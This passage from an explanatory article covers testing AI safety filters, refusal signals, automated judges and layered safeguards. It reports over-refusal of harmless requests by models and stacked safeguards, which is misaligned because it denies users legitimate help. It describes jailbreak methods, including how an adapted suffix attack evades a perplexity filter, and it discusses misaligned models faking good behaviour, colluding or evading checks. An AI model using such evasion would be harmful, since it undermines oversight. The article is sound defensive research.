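Matched inputs deserve the most effort because they give the most direct evidence of what the technique responds to. A baseline can score as well as the technique even if the technique doesn't use the same cue, and a drop on a new data source may only mean that the scores have moved past a fixed threshold.

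An internal intervention also needs a control. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues set one model's refusal signal to the value it had in a model from another pretraining run. This removed about half the difference between the two models' patterns of failure. When they assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the patterns moved further apart, so the reduction did not come from disturbing the signal alone.

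### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose a tester suspects that a filter follows oddness. The tester takes 100 requests and writes four versions of each, which are harmful or harmless and odd or plain. The filter flags these shares:

| | Odd text | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 12% |
| Harmless | 90% | 1% |

An ordinary test set might contain only odd harmful prompts and plain harmless ones. The filter looks excellent on such a set, flagging 96% of the harmful prompts and only 1% of the harmless ones.

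The tester compares the two columns to find the effect of oddness. Oddness raises the flag rate by 96 − 12 = 84 points for harmful prompts and 90 − 1 = 89 points for harmless ones, an average of 86.5. The tester then compares the two rows to find the effect of harm. Harm raises the flag rate by 96 − 90 = 6 points for odd prompts and 12 − 1 = 11 points for plain ones, an average of 8.5. The filter therefore responds mostly to oddness.

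With 100 prompts in each group, the margin of error on each average is about 5 points at 95% confidence, so the filter probably responds slightly to harm. With only 20 in each group, the margin would be about 11 points, and the effect of harm could easily be zero.

A filter that tracked harm might flag 95% of the harmful odd prompts, 93% of the harmful plain ones, 3% of the harmless odd ones and 1% of the harmless plain ones. Harm would raise the flag rate by 92 percentage points and oddness by 2. On the ordinary test set, this filter would flag 95% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, which is slightly worse than the filter that tracks oddness.

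### Harmless requests in disguise

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this form on four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, each in plain text and disguised by replacing ordinary letters with lookalike characters. Studies of such disguises usually send only the harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that two of the models refused.

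| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Llama refused disguised harmless requests as often as disguised harmful ones, so harm had no effect on its refusals once the text was disguised. Testing only the disguised harmful requests would have made Llama look slightly safer than Qwen.

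For Llama, harm raised refusal by 82 points in plain text but made no difference in disguised text. Averages like those in the invented example would be misleading here. On average, the disguise raises refusal by 48 points and harm raises it by 41, which suggests that the model gives them similar weight. Testers should therefore report all four rates alongside any averages.

The disguised requests had altered characters, but they also came inside a template that announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it. Either difference could have caused the extra refusals. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues put ordinary text in the template. Llama then refused 83% of the harmless requests, so the template accounted for most of the change. Qwen refused only 12%, so its extra refusals came from the altered characters.

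They also checked whether the models could read the disguised text. Under a second disguise, one model refused every request, harmful or harmless, but it couldn't read any of them, so its refusals are no evidence of how it responds to harmful requests.

The researchers also found an improvement that they would have missed by testing only harmful requests. They compared successive training stages of another model, Tülu 3. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance, but the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless disguised requests grew by 26 percentage points.

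### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a filter catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test. If it missed 1% of such prompts, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher miss rate would make it even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no more than about 1%. After a test with no misses, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

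This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests also make 300 prompts, but if the filter treats all rewordings of a request alike, there are only 30 independent results and the limit rises to about 10%. Duplicates can also enter a dataset unnoticed. Gringras reports that a validation file with 3,975 rows covered only 3,496 different responses.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. A perfect result on 300 English prompts with gibberish attached gives no limit for fluent prompts or for prompts in Polish. It gives no limit on what an attacker can achieve either, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

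Small differences between techniques or models may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues calculated how far apart four identical models would appear if each answered 100 plain harmful requests. The highest and lowest refusal rates would typically differ by 8 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 16. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

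### Monitoring after deployment

Once a technique is in use, it can start missing most harmful requests with little change in the share of traffic it flags, which is the easiest number to watch. In the earlier example, a service gets a million requests a day, and its filter flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. If attackers switch to fluent prompts and the filter catches only 10 of them, the daily number of flags falls from about 10,090 to 10,010. Chance alone would typically change the total by about 100 from one day to the next, so nobody would notice the drop.

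To find out what the filter misses, reviewers have to label requests it let through. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate but needs many labels. Even after the attackers' switch, only about one unflagged request in 11,000 is harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 33,000 to find three.

Reviewers can save work by reading more of the suspicious requests and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Chang and colleagues did this when they checked the language model that judged their responses. They drew 40% of their first sample from responses on which that judge and a second one disagreed, then weighted each response by how many others it represented. Without the weighting, they would have estimated the judge's accuracy at 76% instead of 88%.

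Reviewers who read the unflagged requests closest to a perplexity filter's threshold will see a lot of slightly odd text and few fluent attacks. It's better to choose suspicious requests with a technique that relies on a different proxy, for example by reading those that a guard model flags and the perplexity filter passes. Chang and colleagues' two judges were right 91% to 95% of the time when they agreed, but one of them was wrong whenever they disagreed.

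A sudden rise in disagreement between two techniques is a warning that one of their proxies may no longer track harm. Agreement is weaker evidence that both proxies still track harm, because two techniques can share a proxy. Reviewers should therefore keep labelling some randomly chosen requests, which may include attacks that both techniques miss.

With these labels, the operator can track the link between proxy and target over time by calculating what share of harmful requests have the proxy. These requests must be found without the filter's help, such as through random sampling or users' reports, because nearly all the harmful requests the filter catches will have the proxy, however many others it misses.

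The operator can also send known harmful and harmless prompts through the live system at regular intervals. If the results change, something in the system has changed. For example, a model update may have shifted a probe's scores. But fixed prompts can't show that attackers have changed, so the operator should also add newly discovered attacks and report their results separately.

### A harm signal that followed the last token

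The tools researchers use to study safety techniques can also follow proxies. In an appendix to their October 2026 study of identically trained models, Chang and colleagues wanted to compare each model's refusal direction with a direction for harm. They calculated the harm direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last token of each instruction. The harmful instructions came from three collections of forbidden requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

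For 21 of the 25 data recipes, harm scores from separate pretraining runs had an average correlation of about 0.99, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the other four. The researchers looked for the cause of this split and found that the token ending the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation in harm scores in 71 of the 75 pretraining runs. It explained only 3% to 5% in the other four runs, and it is still unknown what the direction measures in those runs.

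The likely reason is that the two sets of instructions ended differently. Of the harmful ones, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, most of which presumably ended in a punctuation mark. A rule that flagged every instruction ending in a word would therefore detect 84% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate of 19%. The fourth check requires this kind of baseline.

The researchers then compared each prompt only with others that ended in the same token. The average correlation for the 21 recipes fell to 0.74. They made the same adjustment for the refusal direction, where the last token had explained 19% to 57% of the variation. It barely changed how well the refusal signal accounted for which of two models was more likely to refuse a prompt (from 0.575 to 0.580), so the last token did not explain why the signal matched the models' behaviour.

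Unmatched collections are common in this kind of research. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calculates a refusal direction from 450 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca, so it needs a similar check. Reblitz-Richardson instead calculated a harm direction from harmful and harmless versions of the same requests, which should leave fewer accidental differences.

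### Automated judges

Attack success rates depend on a judge, and the simplest kind counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrases. It is meant to detect harmful help, but uses the absence of those phrases as a proxy. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that such a judge counts an unusually worded refusal, or even a string of meaningless symbols, as a successful attack. It can also miss a successful attack when a response contains a refusal phrase but then gives the forbidden help.

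Researchers still use this method because it is free and gives the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 responses, though it also reports results from a language model judge.

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keyword rules to detect refusals. Gringras later found that such rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. On 11,622 responses, the rules' agreement with a language model judge was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

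A language model used to judge jailbreaks can also do little more than detect whether a response is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues ran their judge on answers to plain harmless requests, where no jailbreak was possible, and it labeled 61% to 70% of them as jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it measured was within one percentage point of the share of responses that weren't refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore decided not to report attack success rates.

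Tone can also mislead language models used as judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording had a large effect on which answers they judged to be safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a figure of up to 98% for how far such wording can flip their preferences. A judge that agrees closely with human labels may still be swayed by tone, because most sets of human labels don't control for it. *Safer or Luckier?* suggests asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation.

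Human labels can at least show how large a judge's errors are. In a second audit by Chang and colleagues, the judge counted 54.9% of responses to jailbreaks as compliance, while two people counted 29.7%. The judge missed very few cases of compliance, but only 52.8% of the responses it counted actually complied. Multiplying 0.549 by 0.528 gives a corrected rate of about 29%. This correction would be wrong for individual models if the judge made more mistakes on some than on others. The researchers found no sign of such differences between data recipes, but they had only about 16 labelled responses for each.

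Human labels have their own biases. The two labelers disagreed 28 times over whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 27 of those cases the one who had registered the study's predictions chose refusal.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of the two test sets contained 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. On this set, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, while a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 77.9% of the time. The published figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge labelled 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly.

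The most accurate judge, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It was right 95.2% of the time on the same set, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

Even this error rate could distort an adaptive test, which usually counts an attack on a request as successful if any of many attempts succeeds. If ten attempts on a request all fail, but the judge has an independent 3.9% chance of marking each one a success, it will report at least one success for about 33% of such requests. The real figure would probably be lower, since a judge's errors on similar responses tend to be correlated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also warns that false positives accumulate in attacks that generate many candidates. Testers should therefore have people check the successes a judge reports, or at least a random sample of them.

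### Proxies that nobody has thought of

This procedure may find only the proxies that someone has already thought of. Chang and colleagues found the last-token problem only because they followed up a strange pattern in their results. They had not set out to test whether punctuation mattered.

Some methods can search for a proxy without testers first guessing what it is. Leaving out a data source can reveal that a classifier relies on something peculiar to that source, even if nobody knows what. Fomin's retention score points to individual features whose weights depend on one dataset. People can then read the texts that activate those features and guess what they have in common. Adaptive attackers don't need to name a proxy either, and testers can look for what their successful prompts lack. A language model could also suggest hundreds of candidate proxies and write matched prompts for each.

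An open-ended search that leaves out one dataset at a time can't reveal a proxy that all the datasets share. If every harmful prompt in every dataset is a direct command, a feature that responds to commands will keep its weight whichever dataset is left out, and it will look like a reliable sign of harm.

A wide search also produces false leads. Someone who tests 200 irrelevant properties at the usual 5% level should expect about ten to appear important, so each candidate needs a fresh test on new prompts. Some properties may matter only in combination, and 200 properties make 19,900 pairs to test.

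The reverse test, which changes the target instead of the proxy, avoids part of the problem. Suppose that removing the harm from 100 requests changes the filter's verdict on 92 of them. A property that stayed the same can't explain those changes on its own, even if no one has thought of it. The only rival explanations left are properties that changed along with the harm, such as the words that expressed it.

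To make it less likely that the filter is reacting to those words, testers can remove the harm in many ways, for instance by changing the object in one request, the purpose in another and whether the person affected has agreed in a third.

For prompt injection, a tester can put the same sentence in the user's message and in a web page. If the verdict differs between the two, the wording can't be the cause, but the sentence's position still might be, so the tester has to vary position separately.

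## Whether a technique that works for an unstated reason is worth keeping

Suppose tests show that a filter responds to odd text and hardly at all to harm. Its operator could switch it off, but there is a reasonable case for keeping it:

1. The filter stops some attacks now.
2. It makes other attacks more expensive.
3. Several imperfect layers of defence can be strong together.
4. So the filter is worth keeping, unless it costs more than it saves.

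The first premise is often true. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests. A perplexity filter blocked every request that had a known gibberish suffix attached, which cut that attack's success rate from 32% to zero. It blocked no fluent prompts, as in the audit by Pratap and colleagues. An operator whose attackers mostly copy known gibberish suffixes would lose real protection by removing this filter.

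### The cost to attackers

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested the second premise in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, without claiming that their filter detects harm. They used the filter to define a threat model, which is a description of what attackers can do. Attackers could use only prompts that resembled ordinary text, and the researchers measured how often the best attacks succeeded within that limit.

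The filter uses counts of how often one token follows another in about a trillion tokens of text. If "the" appears 1,000 times and "door" follows it 20 times, "door" has a probability of 0.02 after "the". The filter adds one to each count so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. It calculates perplexity over every run of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any run reaches 38,276. 99.9% of ordinary text stays below that threshold. Anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection.

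The strongest attack in the study, PRS, puts a request in a fixed template and uses random search to find a suffix. Across ten open models, it succeeded 89% of the time without the filter. The filter stopped nearly all of these prompts, but when Boreiko and colleagues restricted the search to common pairs of tokens, the attack passed the filter and still succeeded 82% of the time. The filter therefore hardly hinders people who adapt the attack, though it does stop those who copy the original.

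On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% for the original, and used about 1.5 times as much computation. The success rate was also 62% against filters that calculate perplexity with a language model, but the attack then needed nearly seven times the original computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation creates a false sense of robustness, because evaluators with limited resources will miss attacks that exist. This is a good reason not to call the model robust, but the extra computation may still deter a casual attacker.

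*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could estimate whether the extra work safeguards create for attackers matters. The developer records how long paid testers take to get past the safeguards, then compares these times with experts' estimates of how long real attackers would persist. If the safeguards add three weeks of work and 80% of potential attackers would give up within two, the safeguards deter most attackers, whichever property the safeguards respond to. The estimate holds only until someone publishes a method that others can copy.

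### Three layers that share a proxy

The third premise is the basis of defence in depth, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applies at every stage from research to public release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the usual calculation, which assumes that layers fail independently and multiplies their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss 0.1%.

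Now suppose that all three depend on the same proxy and that 8% of attacks lack it. Every layer misses those attacks. Each layer still misses 10% in total, so it must also miss a share m of the attacks that do have the proxy:

0.08 + 0.92 × m = 0.10, so m = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022.

If these remaining failures are independent, the three layers together miss

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.08001,

or about 8% of attacks. That is 80 times the rate for independent layers, although a test of each layer alone would give 10% in both cases. More layers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 8%, and an attacker who deliberately avoids the proxy gets past all of them.

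| Layers | Attacks that pass all of them |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| Two layers that share the proxy | 8.04% |
| Three layers that share the proxy | 8.00% |
| Two that share it and an independent one that misses 10% | 0.8% |
| Two that share it and an independent one that misses 40% | 3.2% |

The independent layer that misses 40% scores much worse when tested alone than a third layer that shares the proxy, but it adds far more protection. An operator deciding whether to keep a technique that works by accident therefore needs to know what it catches that the other layers miss.

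### What happens in real stacks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on AI agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
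|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical single miss rate. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers (log 0.052 / log 0.105), and the three invented layers that share a proxy are equivalent to only 1.1.

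The judges may have missed the same actions because those actions were hard to assess, rather than because they shared a proxy. Yang's estimates attribute 32% to 62% of the overlap to difficulty. The result for the fixed patterns is encouraging, but there were too few data to establish independence, and nobody tested the checks against an attack adapted to them. The patterns missed 53% of the actions in a set they were not written for.

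Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards, one of which was a guard model. With no defence, 74% of fluent attacks got through. The best of the other six safeguards alone reduced this to 65%, and all six together reduced it to 57%. The guard model alone let through 3%, and adding the other six reduced this only to 2%. But when a second attack used a language model to rewrite requests, the guard model let through 19%. A stack that depends on one effective safeguard is therefore vulnerable to the attacks that safeguard misses.

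Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted the requests on which separate attacks had beaten each of the six safeguards. This predicted that only 47% would get through the stack, 10 points too few. They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but some of it probably comes from luck in the attackers' searches. For two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance of both is

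p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests, and the correlation between two runs was 0.62, so two runs should both succeed on about 67% of requests. A stack of two probes was also predicted to let through 67%, so the prediction is no evidence that the probes stopped anything. The stack actually let through 75%.

The seven safeguards could fail together without sharing a proxy. On 800 attack prompts, four of them almost always returned the undefended model's answer. A fluent prompt can lack several proxies at once, so two layers that use different proxies can still miss the same attack. To show that two layers are unlikely to fail together, a tester has to show that attacks lacking one proxy usually have the other.

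### How far alignment techniques share failure conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about techniques for making advanced AI systems act as intended. They compare seven techniques under seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- developers won't accept its cost;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early to fake good behaviour;
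- AI systems collude;
- narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes widespread misbehaviour;
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

The judgments of the 49 combinations are based on reasoning from each technique's design and the published research. No experiments were run, and no probabilities were assigned.

| Technique | Method | Conditions in which it fails |
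|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Train on people's ratings of answers | 5 |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | Train on an AI's ratings, based on written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Find and change activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
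| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train on the results | 2 |

The first three are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these alone carries high risk, and that research should favour techniques that fail in different conditions, even if each is less reliable. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because they share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation. That condition affects every technique except Scientist AI. It is also the one most closely related to accidental success, because a model that learned a proxy during safety training may behave badly where the proxy no longer applies.

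The number of conditions that two techniques share is a poor measure of how often they fail together, because some conditions arise much more often than others. Some of Dung and Mai's judgements are also debatable. For example, they write in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in their summary table. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a stack of techniques than as an estimate of its strength.

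### The case for many independent checks

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is more optimistic about combining imperfect methods. It proposes about half a dozen "largely-independent" checks for misalignment in early human-level AI systems, including audits of a model's activations, adversarial tests and monitoring after release. If a check gives a warning, the developers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again. No single check has to be reliable, because a misaligned model would have to evade all of them at once.

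This reasoning could also justify keeping techniques that nobody fully understands. If six checks depend on six unrelated proxies, a dangerous model escapes detection only if it lacks all six. Developers don't need to know what the proxies are, but they do need evidence that the checks fail in different cases. Yang found no clear benefit from combining judges from different companies but some benefit from adding fixed patterns, so using different mechanisms may be more useful than using different suppliers.

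The number of retries matters too, because training models repeatedly until one passes tends to select models that evade the checks. Suppose aligned models always pass, and misaligned ones pass 0.1% of the time if the checks are independent and 8% of the time if they share a proxy. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the chance that a passing model is misaligned is 0.1% with independent checks and about 7% with checks that share a proxy. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, these chances rise to 9% and 89%. Anthropic suggests that an excellent, varied set of checks might withstand thousands of retries, while two or three checks could fail after a handful.

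The plan also requires that the model not be much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because it might then find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of. Researchers must also test the checks together, by deliberately building misaligned models and trying to get them past the whole set. Even if none gets through, that is only indirect evidence of safety. Developers should doubt the whole set if, for example, a model misbehaves in a trap while the tests of its activations find nothing wrong.

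### What it costs to keep a filter

A high block rate can create false confidence if the model would have refused the attacks anyway. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%) but had little effect on which attacks succeeded.

Such a technique also hurts users who make harmless requests. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into other languages and ran them through their filter. It rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29% of the German, 52% of the Polish and 69% of the Finnish. It would probably reject harmless Finnish requests just as often.

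Stacking safeguards can make the problem worse. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts without any safeguards. When seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts led to a refusal with at least one of them. When the safeguards were stacked, 83 did. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes the next safeguard's input. *DefenseComposer* (2026) describes similar problems with defences against prompt injection, including information lost between defences and defences that run in the wrong order.

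Improving a technique that works by accident can also take time away from more useful work. Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the fixed rules, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the new patterns caught no action that a panel of three judges had missed, so the stack as a whole was no better. Developers may gain more by working on direct checks, such as rules about which actions an agent may take, than by improving a filter's score.

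A filter that takes little compute can be worth keeping even if it has known limits. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. If it also prevents two harmful answers a day that nothing else would have stopped, it blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the answers would help someone make a weapon, but not if they would only be rude. Sending flagged requests to a second check instead of refusing them would greatly reduce the number of harmless requests blocked.

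The token-pair filter is probably worth keeping for an English-language service that receives many copied attacks. It needs only a table of counts, and nobody who has read its description would expect it to stop a fluent request. A Finnish-language service should not use it to refuse requests.

### Stating the proxy in a safety case

An operator can make an accidental success defensible by naming the proxy, stating the condition under which it accompanies the target, monitoring that condition, and deciding beforehand what to do if it stops holding. The first two steps correct the justification, and the last two keep it up to date.

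A safety case is a natural place to record this. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that argue a model can't do serious harm from cases that rely on safeguards. A filter belongs in the second kind. An entry for the token-pair filter might read as follows (the figures for the service are invented).

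| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter stops most copied automated attacks. It gives no protection against fluent ones. |
| Proxy | A run of eight tokens with a perplexity of at least 38,276 |
| When it accompanies the target | About 90% of automated attacks on this service contain such a run, because attackers copy published suffixes |
| Monitoring | Each month, reviewers examine 20 automated attacks found without the filter's help |
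| Response | If fewer than 14 contain such a run, the case stops counting the filter as protection, and the operator restricts the service until another safeguard covers the gap |

If the true share stays at 90%, the monthly check would raise a false alarm, with fewer than 14 of the 20 attacks having the proxy, only about 0.2% of the time. If the share fell to 50%, the check would detect the change about 94% of the time. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result when restricting the service would be expensive.

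The rest of the safety case must not rely on the filter for more than this entry claims. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that the risk stays below a set threshold. It depends on narrower claims, including that the test requests represent real misuse and that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Testing continues after release, and the developer commits to correcting problems within a period such as a month. Another claim is that only limited harm could occur during that time if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

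Reviewers should also look for claims that share a proxy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of "defeaters", or reasons a safety case might fail. One is that two claims about a model's inability to cause harm rest on the same proxy evaluation. The same objection would apply to a safety case that listed three filters as separate protections when all three responded to odd text.

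Companies do not always state such assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for not spelling out the many assumptions it acknowledges its safety cases depend on. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". An operator can write the entry for a single filter long before a full safety case exists.
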